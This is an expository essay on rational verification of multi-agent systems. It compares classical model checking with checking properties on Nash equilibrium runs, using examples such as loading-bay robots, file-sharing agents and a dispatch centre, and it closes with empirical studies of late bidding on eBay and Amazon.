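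Because Strategy Logic is so general, checking a formula takes time that is polynomial in the size of the model but nonelementary in the size of the formula, and the difficulty grows with each alternation between ∃ and ∀. Mogavero and colleagues therefore studied a fragment in which each block of quantifiers and bindings applies to a single temporal goal. This fragment contains ATL\* and is no harder to check than ATL\*. The equilibrium formula lies outside it because that formula compares the outcomes of several bindings.

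Checking for equilibria also changes which systems count as equivalent. Two graphs are bisimilar if each can match the other's moves step by step, with the same propositions true at every step. Bisimilar graphs satisfy the same LTL and CTL formulas, so a verifier may replace a large graph with a smaller bisimilar one. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) shows that if strategies depend on the sequence of states visited so far, one graph can have a Nash equilibrium while a bisimilar graph has none. A reduction that is safe for classical verification may therefore create or destroy equilibria.

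### Two components with a goal each

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński had already given each of two components its own goal in 2004, when they introduced secure equilibria. Brice describes a secure equilibrium as one in which no player can deviate to harm another without also harming themselves. For two agents with one goal each, this amounts to a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's first priority is to make its own goal true and its second is to make the other agent's goal false.

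Brice illustrates the idea with two people who are asked in turn to sign a document and who earn money only if both sign. The profile in which both sign is secure, because anyone who refuses to sign also loses money.

Suppose robot 2 enters the loading bay first and robot 1 enters second. Once robot 2 has been in the bay, its goal F in2 remains true. It can then enter again at the same tick as robot 1, ruining robot 1's chances without affecting its own goal. So this Nash equilibrium is not secure.

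The only secure equilibrium run is an immediate collision. If only one robot ever gets into the bay, the other could collide with it in the doorway and lose nothing. If both get in, the one that went first could instead have kept the other out, again losing nothing. So neither robot gets in during a secure equilibrium run. They must collide at the first tick, because if both stayed out, either could gain by entering alone. Such an equilibrium exists because, when each robot's strategy is to drive in whenever the bay is empty, neither can get in by switching strategies.

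The definition again assumes a hostile environment, but only as a tie-breaker. This assumption makes sense for a company that has reason to fear malice from its competitor, but two companies that are indifferent to each other can take turns.

Mogavero and colleagues later wrote a similar condition in Strategy Logic. In a "stability profile", no agent can switch strategies and make another agent's goal false while leaving its own result unchanged. When two agents have one goal each, the Nash equilibria that are also stability profiles are exactly the secure ones, because neither agent can improve its own result by switching from a Nash equilibrium. Mogavero and colleagues mention the prisoner's dilemma as a game with unstable equilibria. In their version, two accomplices stay free as long as neither testifies against the other. If each only wants to stay free, mutual silence is an equilibrium,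 but it is unstable because either could testify, stay free and send the other to jail.

In *Reasoning about temporal properties of rational play* (2008), Bulling, Jamroga and Dix extended ATL to let the user vary the definition of rational play. A formula can specify which set of strategy profiles counts as rational, then describe what a coalition can ensure if the agents use only those profiles. The set might contain the Nash equilibria or the profiles that satisfy another solution concept. The user still has to describe the set, including the preferences it depends on.

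### Iterated Boolean games

In 2013 Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge studied a model in which any number of agents have temporal goals and the goals are part of the system. An *iterated Boolean game* consists of

- a finite set of agents 1, …, n;
- a finite set Φ of Boolean variables, divided into non-empty sets Φ1, …, Φn with no variable in common, where agent i alone controls the variables in Φi;
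- for each agent i, an LTL formula γi over the variables in Φ, which is the agent's goal.

In each of infinitely many rounds, all agents simultaneously choose any truth values for the variables they control. Together, these choices give a truth value to every variable in Φ, and the sequence of these valuations is the run. Each goal γi is true or false of that run. A goal can include variables that other agents control, so an agent may need the others' help to satisfy its goal.

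A strategy for agent i is a finite-state machine with output. It has a finite set Qi of internal states, including an initial state. An output function τi assigns to each internal state a choice of values for Φi. A transition function δi takes the current internal state and the values of all the variables in the round just played, and gives the next internal state. The finite memory of these machines is enough for agents in this model. A profile of such machines produces a single run, which eventually repeats the same block of rounds forever because the machines have only finitely many combined states. Nash equilibrium has its usual definition.

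The loading bay can serve as an example if each round stands for a tick on which the bay is empty. Robot 1 controls e1 ("robot 1 enters") and robot 2 controls e2. An iterated Boolean game has no permanent states, so the goals have to record that nobody gets in after a collision:

γ1 = (¬(e1 ∧ e2)) U (e1 ∧ ¬e2)

γ2 = (¬(e1 ∧ e2)) U (e2 ∧ ¬e1)

The first formula means that robot 1 enters alone at some point and that there is no collision before then. The "early" strategy for robot 1 is a machine with two internal states. It makes e1 true in the initial state, then moves to the other state and keeps e1 false forever. The "late" strategy for robot 2 needs three states, in which e2 is false, then true, then false forever. Together they produce a run on which only e1 is true in round 0, only e2 in round 1, and neither afterwards. Both goals are true on this run, so the profile is an equilibrium.

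LTL synthesis is the special case with two agents whose goals are φ and ¬φ. In the general case, no agent's goal has a special status. A user supplies a separate formula φ and asks whether it holds on some equilibrium run (E-Nash) or on all of them (A-Nash). For φ = G ¬(e1 ∧ e2), which means that the robots never collide, the answer to E-Nash is "yes" because of the equilibrium just described, but the answer to A-Nash is "no" because in another equilibrium both robots always drive in.

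### An operator for equilibrium runs

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledged in 2014 that iterated Boolean games are not a realistic model of concurrent programs. In these games any valuation can follow any other, which is why the collision had to go into the goals. They replaced this model with reactive games, in which the agents' choices determine the next state on an explicit graph called the arena. The loading bay, with its permanent collision state, can be an arena without changes, and the goals are again F in1 and F in2.

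The 2013 model also had no formal language for statements about equilibria, so researchers had to reason about them from outside the model. Gutierrez and colleagues supplied such a language, Equilibrium Logic. It adds the operator [NE]φ to a branching-time logic that includes both LTL and CTL. [NE]φ means that φ holds on all Nash equilibrium computations of the system. Its dual, ⟨NE⟩φ, abbreviates ¬[NE]¬φ and means that φ holds on at least one.

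[NE]φ is true at position t of a run ρ if φ is true at position t of every run that results from a Nash equilibrium and agrees with ρ before position t. Unlike a CTL formula, [NE]φ therefore depends on how the system reached its present state. At position 0 there is no history, so [NE]φ expresses the A-Nash question and ⟨NE⟩φ the E-Nash question.

In the loading bay, ⟨NE⟩(F in1 ∧ F in2) is true because the robots can take turns in equilibrium, and [NE](F in1 ∧ F in2) is false because they can also collide in equilibrium. In other systems the second formula may also be true. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a dispatch centre where both agents' goals are true on every equilibrium run, but not on every run.

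With the new operator, we can express the existence of an equilibrium as ⟨NE⟩true. ATL\* and the 2007 version of Strategy Logic cannot express it for games with several players and LTL goals, as Gutierrez and colleagues pointed out, but the version by Mogavero and colleagues can. Their version can also express ⟨NE⟩ψ for any LTL formula ψ, provided that the agents have LTL goals and that both their strategies and the arena are deterministic. In this case the 2014 logic adds no expressive power. Its contribution is to move the goals from the formula into the game. If the owner of robot 2 decides to wreck the bay, we change γ2 in the game and keep [NE]φ the same.

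The meaning of "rational" is also fixed outside the formula. Gutierrez and colleagues use Nash equilibrium by default but allow other solution concepts. The longer version of *Reasoning about Equilibria in Game-like Concurrent Systems* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2016) also covers dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best for it whatever the others do, and agents with several goals in order of priority.

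Their definition of a game does not specify where the goals come from. One example in the longer version is a workplace where employees decide with whom to work, and the coalitions they form determine which tasks they can perform. A manager wants the tasks done in a certain order or a certain number of times. She assigns each employee a responsibility, such as making sure that one task never comes before another, and he is assumed to adopt it as his sole goal γi. The question is whether she can assign the responsibilities so that her own objectives, φ, hold in all Nash equilibria.

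## The claim that every agent carries its own specification, 2016 to 2021

The manager in that example can choose her employees' goals because they work for her, but when the agents in a system belong to different companies, nobody can choose goals for all of them. Wooldridge and colleagues argued in 2016 that the classical idea of a correct system does not suit such cases, and that we should judge each agent by its own goal.

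### The argument in four steps

The core of the argument takes only a few sentences. Its steps are:

1. The agents in a multi-agent system act for different principals, who delegate their goals to them.
2. Nothing requires these goals to agree. They may be compatible, but they may also conflict.
3. There is therefore no single specification φ by which to judge whether the whole system is correct.
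4. Instead, the agents "each carry their own specification". An agent is correct if it acts rationally to achieve the goal that its principal gave it.

Wooldridge and colleagues also argued that some possible runs never occur because no rational choices lead to them, and gave bidding on eBay as an example. This point about prediction could be true even in a system with an agreed specification φ.

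Steps 1 and 2 were not new. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) complained that virtually everyone who studied interacting AI programs made the "benevolent agent assumption", which is that the programs have identical or non-conflicting goals. One of its counterexamples was an automated secretary that has to agree a schedule with another secretary while representing its own owner's wishes. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) described agents that serve distinct parties and whose designers use no global notion of utility, "not even an implicit one". Both papers studied how such agents could negotiate, whereas Wooldridge and colleagues drew a conclusion about verification.

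Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. The two haulage companies could want different things but both operate under a safety rule that forbids collisions, and a verifier could then judge the whole loading bay by G ¬crash. The argument needs a further premise to rule this out, for example that nobody has authority over all the agents. Wooldridge and colleagues do not state one, but this premise fits their account of the classical case, where φ describes what the designer finds acceptable. A system with several owners may have no such designer, in which case the powers to choose φ, assign fault and order repairs are divided among the principals.

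Step 4 also needs support, because even if each agent has its own specification γi, we could call the agent correct only when γi comes true, rather than whenever it chooses rationally.

### How the wording changed

The 2016 paper makes a stronger claim after step 4, that attempting to apply a single standard "does not help to understand the behaviour of the system". This is hard to reconcile with a concession earlier on the same page, where Wooldridge and colleagues call ordinary model checking of a multi-agent system "entirely legitimate" and say that it might yield important insights. The loading bay shows why the concession is right. With the lock in place, no run contains a collision, so G ¬crash is true whatever the two companies want. We learn this fact about the system's behaviour by checking one formula against all the runs.

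*From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge, 2017) kept the 2016 sentence but softened the text around it. The 2016 text said that the classical analysis missed "a very big part of the story", and the 2017 paper changed this to "a key part". It also described the classical notion of correctness as "of limited value" in multi-agent systems, which implies that it has some value there.

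Some of the same researchers restated the argument in a 2021 survey of rational verification but left the sentence out. They also changed the introduction. The 2016 version had called the classical view inappropriate for multi-agent systems and said it was more appropriate to ask how the system behaves when agents act rationally. In 2021 they wrote only that it is appropriate, not more appropriate, to ask this.

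One change instead made the claim stronger. The 2016 paper says that there is no single specification, but the survey says that there *can be* none. The premises do not support this, because principals who are free to disagree may still happen to want the same thing. The survey does not explain any of these changes, and some, such as the return of the phrase about a very big part of the story, may be only editing. But the 2021 text is easier to defend than the 2016 paper on whether a single φ is useful, and harder to defend on whether one can exist.

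### Can the goals be merged into one formula?

If we could construct a suitable φ from the agents' goals, step 3 would be false even without a designer. The difficult case is a direct conflict between goals. Suppose company 1 wants its robot to enter the bay at some point, and company 2 wants to keep that robot out. Then γ1 = F in1 and γ2 = ¬γ1, which is equivalent to G ¬in1.

As with the two owners of the message buffer, no run satisfies the conjunction γ1 ∧ γ2, so every system fails. The disjunction γ1 ∨ γ2 is a tautology, so every system passes. Adding the lock or sealing the doorway would not change either verdict.

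More complicated Boolean combinations work no better. Exactly one of the two goals is true on any run, so the truth of a combination depends only on which one it is. Every combination is therefore equivalent to "true", "false", γ1 or γ2. Checking either of the first two reveals nothing about the system, and the other two make one company's goal the standard for both.

We could instead give each goal a weight, score each run by adding up the weights of the goals that are true on it, and pass any run whose score reaches some threshold. If γ1 has weight 3, γ2 has weight 2 and the threshold is 3, a run passes exactly when γ1 is true. If we swap the weights, it passes exactly when γ2 is true. With equal weights, all runs get the same score. So whoever chooses the weights and the threshold decides which company wins. Wooldridge and colleagues mention weighted formulas only as a way to describe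 what a single agent prefers, and a single agent has a principal who can set the weights.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein explained that agents with different owners would not accept a sum as their standard because, in general, no agent would take a lower utility just to increase the total. They relied mainly on Pareto optimality instead. An agreement is Pareto optimal if no other agreement would give one agent more without giving another less. This needs no weights, so it is a better candidate for a neutral standard. However, it rules out runs only when the companies' interests overlap. When γ2 = ¬γ1, every run is Pareto optimal, since making one goal true makes the other false. With the original goals F in1 and F in2, the Pareto-optimal runs are the ones on which both goals are true, so the test is the same as γ1 ∧ γ2.

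With three or more parties, voting is another option. Suppose the owner of the bay collects a fee for every visit, and so wants both robots to keep coming back. Each haulage company now wants permanent use of the bay for its own robot and not for the other. The three parties vote on three requirements:

| | Robot 1 keeps returning (G F in1) | Robot 2 keeps returning (G F in2) | They do not both keep returning |
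|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Company 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Owner of the bay | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but no run meets all three requirements that the majority supports. *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* (2011) describes the general problem. Majority voting can turn consistent individual opinions into an inconsistent collective one, so people who want a consistent decision must first choose a method for reaching it.

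Such methods exist. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) mentions propositional belief merging, a general framework in which agents combine their beliefs, preferences or goals into a collective outcome that has to satisfy given logical constraints. Researchers evaluate the merging methods by checking which of a set of postulates they satisfy. But somebody still needs the authority to choose the method and the constraints, and the companies have to accept the result.

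Merging therefore fails when goals conflict directly, as step 3 requires, but it does not fail in every multi-agent system. For example, F in1 and F in2 are compatible, and neither haulage company would object to a loading bay that guaranteed both. The premises support only the claim that the principals' goals do not *in general* determine a φ.

### Correct in relation to the other agents

Step 4 gives the word "correct" a new meaning. If rationality means Nash equilibrium, an agent acts rationally when its strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, meaning that it cannot gain by switching alone. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) describes a system's behaviour as correct when the agents act optimally for their goals, assuming the others do so too.

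An example from the 2016 paper shows what this involves. Two agents share files over a network. On every tick each of them tries either to upload or to download, and a download succeeds only if the other agent uploads on the same tick. Each wants to download successfully infinitely often. If u1 means that agent 1 tries to upload and d1 that it tries to download, and similarly for agent 2, the goals are

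γ1 = G F (d1 ∧ u2)

γ2 = G F (d2 ∧ u1).

Consider three strategies. "Only download" means downloading on every tick. "Upload first" means uploading on ticks 0, 2, 4 and so on and downloading on the others, and "download first" is the reverse. The table shows which goals come true:

| | Agent 2 only downloads | Agent 2 uploads first | Agent 2 downloads first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 only downloads | neither (equilibrium) | γ1 (equilibrium) | γ1 (equilibrium) |
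| Agent 1 uploads first | γ2 (equilibrium) | neither | both (equilibrium) |
| Agent 1 downloads first | γ2 (equilibrium) | both (equilibrium) | neither |

These are equilibria of the full game, in which agents can use any strategy. The three strategies in the table do not react to the other agent, so an agent facing one of them can achieve its goal if and only if the other agent uploads infinitely often. If an agent's goal is false in an equilibrium cell, the other agent never uploads, so changing strategy would not make the goal true.

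"Upload first" is a best reply to "download first" but not to itself. If both agents upload first, they always upload at the same time and download at the same time, so neither download ever succeeds and both strategies are incorrect. Either owner alone could fix the problem by switching to "download first". If both switch, the agents again upload and download at the same time, and both strategies are still incorrect.

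A subroutine that meets its specification still meets it after someone replaces another subroutine, as long as its preconditions hold. In a multi-agent system, replacing agent 2 can make agent 1 incorrect even if agent 1 and its goal stay the same. We therefore can't certify an agent by itself unless its strategy is dominant, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative no matter what the other agents do.

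Within the table, "only download" is dominant for agent 1 because it does at least as well as the other two rows in every column. It is also dominant by the definition that Finkbeiner and Passing (2022), in *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)*, use for the processes in a distributed system. A strategy is dominant for φ if, for every sequence of inputs, either it satisfies φ or no other strategy would have satisfied φ on the same inputs. We should not blame a process for a failure it could not have prevented. "Only download" meets this definition because it achieves agent 1's goal whenever agent 2 uploads infinitely often, and no strategy could achieve that goal otherwise.

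However, this definition compares strategies on a fixed sequence of inputs, and another agent may change its behaviour in response to the strategy chosen. Suppose agent 2 uploads only on the tick after agent 1 has uploaded. Then agent 1 never gets anything if it only downloads, but it succeeds if it uploads first and then alternates.

Agent 1 has no dominant strategy if agent 2 can use any possible strategy. Whichever action agent 1 takes on the first tick, agent 2's strategy might be to upload on every later tick if agent 1 started with the other action, and never to upload otherwise. Agent 1 then fails, but it would have succeeded by starting with the other action and downloading from then on. So nobody can certify either agent in this game without assuming something about the other one.

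### Choosing correctly and still failing

If both agents only download, each strategy is a best reply to the other and both goals are false. By the definition in step 4 the agents are correct, although neither ever receives a file. Wooldridge and colleagues confirmed this equilibrium with EAGLE, a prototype tool that checks whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium. They also described equilibria in which both agents succeed, and said that every equilibrium is one of these two kinds. The table contradicts this, because in four cells only one agent succeeds and the profile still meets their definition of an equilibrium.

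The reverse case, in which an agent chooses wrongly but still succeeds, can't arise when goals are simply true or false, because any strategy that makes the goal true is a best reply, however careless. A robot that drives into the doorway without checking counts as correct if the other robot happens to stay outside.

The standard also rules out nothing for an agent that cannot achieve its goal. If agent 1 only downloads, every strategy of agent 2 is a best reply, including one that uploads forever and gets nothing in return. In the loading bay, suppose robot 2 drives in whenever the bay is empty. Robot 1 can't get in, so by this standard it is correct whether it stays outside or causes a collision. Its owner would presumably object to a collision. The owner could give robot 1 ranked goals, with F in1 first and G ¬crash second, and then only staying outside would be a best reply.

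Whether an agent chose well from its owner's point of view is a separate question, because the owner may not know what the other agents will do. The game in which each robot enters early or late has one equilibrium for each order of entry. If each company expects the equilibrium in which its own robot goes first, both robots enter early and collide. Neither strategy is a best reply to the other, but each would have been optimal in the equilibrium its company expected. Assuming that the other agent also acts optimally does not help, because that assumption fits both equilibria.

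In 2017, Gutierrez and colleagues described an agent's goal in two ways that lead to different conclusions here. They wrote that an agent is required to *try* to accomplish its goal, and also that we can interpret the goal as a specification the agent should *satisfy*. Two agents that only download meet the first requirement, at least if trying means playing a best reply, but fail the second. Step 4 uses the first, which makes sense because an owner can reasonably demand that an agent make the best of its situation, but not that it download files from an agent that refuses to upload any.

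In 2020, Gutierrez and colleagues asked why correct behaviour should correspond to rational behaviour. They called the question legitimate, mainly because game theorists have many notions of rationality, and a run that counts as correct under Nash equilibrium may not count under a stricter notion. They answered that Nash equilibrium is a natural starting point. This is a reason to prefer one notion of rationality to another, but it does not explain why a system should count as correct when everyone in it chooses rationally and nobody gets what they want. The reason about owners does not explain this either, because it concerns only the individual agents.

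### Agents that share an owner or a goal

Step 1 is false for a system with a single owner. *Working Together*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, says we can assume benevolence in this case. If we own the whole system, we can design the agents to help each other whenever asked, which makes the design much simpler.

The classical standard then applies again. Suppose one company owns both file-sharing agents and wants both to receive files, so φ = γ1 ∧ γ2. If both agents only download, the system violates φ and is incorrect, even though neither agent could improve the result alone. The company can fix this by reprogramming both at once, so that one uploads first and the other downloads first.

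Agents with one owner can still conflict. Rosenschein and Genesereth imagined robots that build a space station together. The robots share an overall goal but have different tasks, and small conflicts arise when fuel runs low or an object drifts off. They suggested that the robots could settle these conflicts by negotiating. Whether a settlement is good still depends on what the owner wants built, so there is still a single φ.

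Sometimes the goal is to verify one component with a single owner rather than the whole system, as with Brice's self-driving car. The owner can check the car against φ without claiming that φ is the right standard for everyone else on the road.

Different owners may also happen to give their agents the same goal γ. Steps 1 and 2 are still true, because the owners are different and nothing required them to agree. But step 3 is false, since γ can serve as φ and no principal has a reason to object. The words "can be" in the 2021 survey wrongly exclude this case.

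Even when agents share a goal, each can be correct while the system is not. Suppose both file-sharing agents have the goal γ1 ∧ γ2. If both only download, the system does not satisfy that goal, but each agent is still playing a best reply because neither can make the other upload. The profile is therefore an equilibrium.

Finkbeiner and Passing give a similar example. Two processes must each eventually send a message, so φ = F m1 ∧ F m2. Each process waits for the other's message before sending its own. This strategy is dominant by their definition, because if the other message arrives, the process sends its own and φ is true, and if it never arrives, φ is false whatever the process does. But when both processes wait, neither sends anything. This failure cannot occur with a safety property that the two processes can jointly guarantee, because two dominant strategies for a safety property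 always combine into a dominant strategy for the pair.

The two definitions of a rational choice give different results in this example. The waiting strategies are dominant on fixed inputs, but they do not form a Nash equilibrium. If one process sent its message immediately, the other would receive it and reply, so each process would gain by switching. Agreement on φ is therefore not enough to determine whether the individual components are correct.

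Finkbeiner and Passing replace dominance with a stricter condition, delay-dominance, under which a strategy also has to make progress towards φ at least as quickly as the alternatives. If a system can satisfy φ, delay-dominant strategies for its processes together satisfy it, provided that the automaton for φ meets a technical condition. A company that owns one agent can impose delay-dominance only on that agent, not on every process in the system as a designer can.

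Separate owners can get some of the same benefit from an agreement. In Rosenschein and Genesereth's model, each agent lists the joint moves it is willing to accept, and a move that appears on every list can become a binding deal. They proved that if one joint move gives every agent a higher payoff than another, each agent has a rational list that omits the worse move. They had not been able to prove a comparable result for agents that cannot communicate.

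The two file-sharing agents could use such a deal to escape the equilibrium in which neither gets anything. Agent 1 might promise to upload on even ticks and agent 2 on odd ones. Their owners would then have a standard that covers both agents and differs from either agent's goal. If agent 1 downloaded on every tick while agent 2 kept its promise, agent 1 would achieve γ1 and be playing a best reply, but it would break the deal.

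## What happens to reachability and invariance when agents choose rationally

Judging each agent by its own goal does not determine what the system as a whole will do. To find out, we can still check a temporal formula φ, but only on the equilibrium runs. The formula can express any property that a customer, a regulator or the owner of one agent wants to know about, and no longer has to describe correct behaviour.

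### The same questions about fewer runs

Write NE(M) for the set of Nash equilibria of a system M. In this notation, the E-Nash and A-Nash questions, as Wooldridge and colleagues defined them, are:

- E-Nash: is there a profile σ in NE(M) such that ρ(σ) ⊨ φ?
- A-Nash: does ρ(σ) ⊨ φ hold for every profile σ in NE(M)?

If σ ranges over all strategy profiles instead of only those in NE(M), E-Nash becomes checking whether some run satisfies the property, and A-Nash becomes checking whether every run does.

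When agents choose rationally, reachability becomes the claim that some Nash equilibrium leads to a bad state (E-Nash for F bad), and invariance becomes the claim that no Nash equilibrium does (A-Nash for G ¬bad). The two claims are still negations of each other, but either can differ in truth value from its classical version.

### The dispatch centre

The dispatch centre that Gutierrez and colleagues described in 2014 is a small system where this happens. Two agents share a resource, and in each round each agent either asks for it or idles. An agent that asks alone gets the resource. If both ask, neither gets it. To punish greed, if one agent asks alone in two consecutive rounds, the centre gives the resource to the other agent forever, whatever they do afterwards.

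The arena has five states, and play starts in N:

| State | Who has the resource | Next state if agent 1 asks alone | Next state if agent 2 asks alone | Next state if both ask or both idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Nobody | A1 | A2 | N |
| A1 | Agent 1 | L1 | A2 | N |
| A2 | Agent 2 | A1 | L2 | N |
| L1 | Agent 2, forever | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| L2 | Agent 1, forever | L2 | L2 | L2 |

Let has1 be true in states A1 and L2, where agent 1 has the resource, and let has2 be true in states A2 and L1, where agent 2 has it. Let locked be true in L1 and L2. Each agent wants to have the resource infinitely often, so γ1 = G F has1 and γ2 = G F has2.

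A model checker that searches from N finds the path N, A1, L1, on which agent 1 asks alone twice, so EF locked is true and AG ¬locked is false. The formula γ1 ∧ γ2 also fails on some runs. For example, if both agents ask in every round, the system stays in N and neither ever gets the resource.

Yet no equilibrium run reaches L1 or L2. Gutierrez and colleagues stated that both agents get the resource infinitely often in every equilibrium but did not include a proof, so a short one follows.

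Fix any deterministic strategy for agent 2. Since it is a fixed rule, what agent 2 will do next follows from the history so far. Agent 1 can therefore use this reply:

- If agent 2 is about to ask, idle.
- If agent 2 is about to idle, ask, unless agent 1 asked in the previous round.

Agent 1 never asks in two consecutive rounds, so it never triggers the punishment. It asks only when agent 2 is idling, so it gets the resource whenever it asks. If agent 2 idles infinitely often, in each of those rounds agent 1 either asks successfully or did so in the round before, so it gets the resource infinitely often. If agent 2 idles only finitely often, from some point on agent 2 asks in every round while agent 1 idles. Within two such rounds, agent 2 triggers the punishment, and agent 1 has the resource forever after. γ1 is therefore true in both cases.

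By symmetry, agent 2 also has a successful reply to every deterministic strategy of agent 1. If an agent's goal were false in some profile, the agent could gain by switching to such a reply, so the profile would not be an equilibrium. Both goals are therefore true on every equilibrium run. Since γ1 is false on any run that reaches L1, and γ2 is false on any run that reaches L2, no equilibrium run reaches either state.

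The game has equilibria, so this is not vacuously true. Suppose agent 1 asks in rounds 0, 2, 4 and so on, and agent 2 asks in the rounds between. The run is N, A1, A2, A1, A2, … Both goals are true on it, so neither agent can do better and the profile is an equilibrium.

In 2016 Gutierrez and colleagues used the same kind of argument for the manager who assigns goals to her employees. The reply there is a machine that runs internal copies of the other agents' machines to predict their next moves. In the dispatch centre, this machine would also have to remember whether agent 1 asked in the previous round.

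The proof does not assume that agent 1 would know agent 2's strategy, because a profile is not an equilibrium if a better reply exists, even one the agent has no way to find. The better reply also depends on agent 2's strategy, and no single strategy for agent 1 works against all of them. Whatever deterministic strategy agent 1 uses, agent 2 could ask and idle exactly when agent 1 does, which keeps the system in N forever. In the notation of alternating-time temporal logic, ⟨⟨{1}⟩⟩γ1 is false. A designer who treated agent 2 as a hostile environment would correctly conclude that agent 1 cannot ensure its goal, but agent 2 would have to give up its own goal to stop agent 1 in this way.

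### Which verdicts carry over

The table compares the classical and equilibrium answers for several properties of the dispatch centre:

| Property | Some run | Every run | Some equilibrium run (E-Nash) | Every equilibrium run (A-Nash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(has1 ∧ has2): the agents never have the resource at the same time | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| G ¬locked: neither agent ever loses the resource forever | yes | no | yes | yes |
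| γ1 ∧ γ2: both agents get it infinitely often | yes | no | yes | yes |
| X has1: agent 1 gets it in the first round | yes | no | yes | no |
| F locked: one agent loses the resource forever | yes | no | no | no |

Every equilibrium run is a run, so if φ holds on every run, it holds on every equilibrium run, and if φ holds on some equilibrium run, it holds on some run. The table shows that neither converse is true. G ¬locked holds on every equilibrium run but not on every run, and F locked holds on some run but on no equilibrium run.

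A classical proof of safety therefore still holds when we add goals to the model, change those goals, or replace Nash equilibrium with another solution concept, because any set of "rational" runs is a subset of all runs. Someone who has proved G ¬(has1 ∧ has2) for the dispatch centre need not know anything about the agents' owners. Similarly, if a classical check finds that agents cannot reach a state, rational agents cannot reach it either.

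The other two classical verdicts do not carry over. When an invariance check fails, the counterexample may be a run that no agents with these goals would produce, as with N, A1, L1. A positive reachability verdict can lead us to expect, wrongly, that something good will happen. In the loading bay, suppose company 1 wants its robot to get in (γ1 = F in1) and company 2 wants to keep that robot out (γ2 = G ¬in1). The state where robot 1 is in the bay is reachable. But robot 2 can keep robot 1 out by driving in whenever the bay is empty, so γ2 is true on every equilibrium run and robot 1 never gets in.

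An agent's goal can be achievable on some run but on no equilibrium run. However, Gutierrez and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that if some run satisfies every agent's goal, then some equilibrium run does too, since no agent has a reason to leave a profile that already achieves its goal. Other equilibria may still be worse. The two haulage companies with the goals F in1 and F in2 can both succeed by taking turns, but in another equilibrium their robots collide at once, because a robot that always drives in leaves the other with no successful reply. The dispatch centre has no such bad equilibrium, because an agent that always asks for the resource can lose it forever.

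### Late bids on eBay and Amazon

Wooldridge and colleagues' eBay example is about sniping, which means bidding at the last possible moment. Economists have compared sniping under two sets of auction rules, which gives some evidence of how much incentives determine which runs occur.

Around 2000, eBay and Amazon both ran second-price auctions. Bidders entered the most they were willing to pay, and the site bid on their behalf. The highest bidder won and paid a small increment above the second-highest bid. On eBay, the auction ended at a fixed time. On Amazon, any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction, which ended only after ten minutes without a bid. Both sites accepted bids in the final seconds before the scheduled end, so a late bid was reachable in both systems.

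eBay and Amazon gave bidders different incentives to bid late. Suppose Ann values an item at $9 but enters only enough to stay in the lead, and her current bid is $3. Bob values the item at $8, and the increment is 25 cents. If he enters $8 early, Ann keeps raising her bid until she leads again, and he loses. If he enters $8 in the last second on eBay, she has no time to respond and he wins for $3.25. On Amazon, a last-second bid extends the auction, so Ann can respond and Bob gains nothing by waiting.

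Late bidding can also be profitable when both bidders are sophisticated. Ockenfels and Roth (2001), in *Late and Multiple Bidding in Second Price Internet Auctions*, modelled auctions in which a very late bid may fail to arrive. Suppose two bidders each value an item at $10, the minimum price is $1, and a late bid arrives with probability 0.8. If an early bid starts a bidding war up to $10, neither bidder makes a profit. If both wait and bid $10 at the last moment, each has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of being the only one whose bid arrives, which would earn them $9. Each therefore has an expected profit of $1.44, at the seller's expense. If late bids always arrived, the price would be $10 and neither would profit.

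In 2002 Roth and Ockenfels, in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, reported data on 480 auctions with 2,279 bidders. The sample had 120 auctions of computers and 120 of antiques from each site. For Amazon they measured each bid's timing against the deadline that would have applied without that bid and any later ones. The results were:

| | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
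| Bidders who placed their last bid in the final hour | 20% | 7% |
| Computer auctions with a bid in the final five minutes | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques auctions with a bid in the final five minutes | 59% | about 3% |
| Auctions with a bid in the final minute | 89 of 240 | 1 of 240 |
| Auctions with a bid in the final ten seconds | 29 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

Procrastination could explain late bidding in general, but it should affect both sites equally. More experienced bidders also bid later on eBay and, less clearly, earlier on Amazon, as one would expect if they were learning to respond to the rules. The difference between antiques and computers on eBay also fits a desire to protect expert knowledge. An expert's early bid on an antique reveals that it is valuable, while a late bid leaves others no time to use that information.

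Roth and Ockenfels also sent a questionnaire to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay. About a fifth replied, and 91% of those said they usually planned from early in the auction to bid late. They were aware of the risk, since 86% had started at least one bid that came too late.

An obvious weakness of these data is that buyers and sellers chose their own site, so people who like to bid late may have preferred eBay. To rule this out, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, assigned participants to auction types at random. Thirty groups of six people met in changing pairs to bid for artificial items. Each bidder privately learned what the item was worth to them, a random amount between $6 and $10, and the winner received that amount minus the price in cash.

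An auction began with an early stage, which continued until neither bidder wanted to bid. Then each bidder could submit one late bid. In two versions modelled on eBay, the auction ended there, and late bids arrived with probability 80% in one and 100% in the other. In the Amazon version, late bids arrived with probability 80%, and any that arrived reopened the early stage. A sealed-bid version served as a benchmark.

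In the first auction, about 40% of bidders bid late in each of the three versions with two stages. By the eighteenth, the share had fallen to about 10% in the Amazon version, but had risen to about 50% in the eBay version with unreliable late bids and to about 80% in the eBay version with reliable ones. The ending rule alone can therefore produce a large difference in behaviour, at least among people with some practice.

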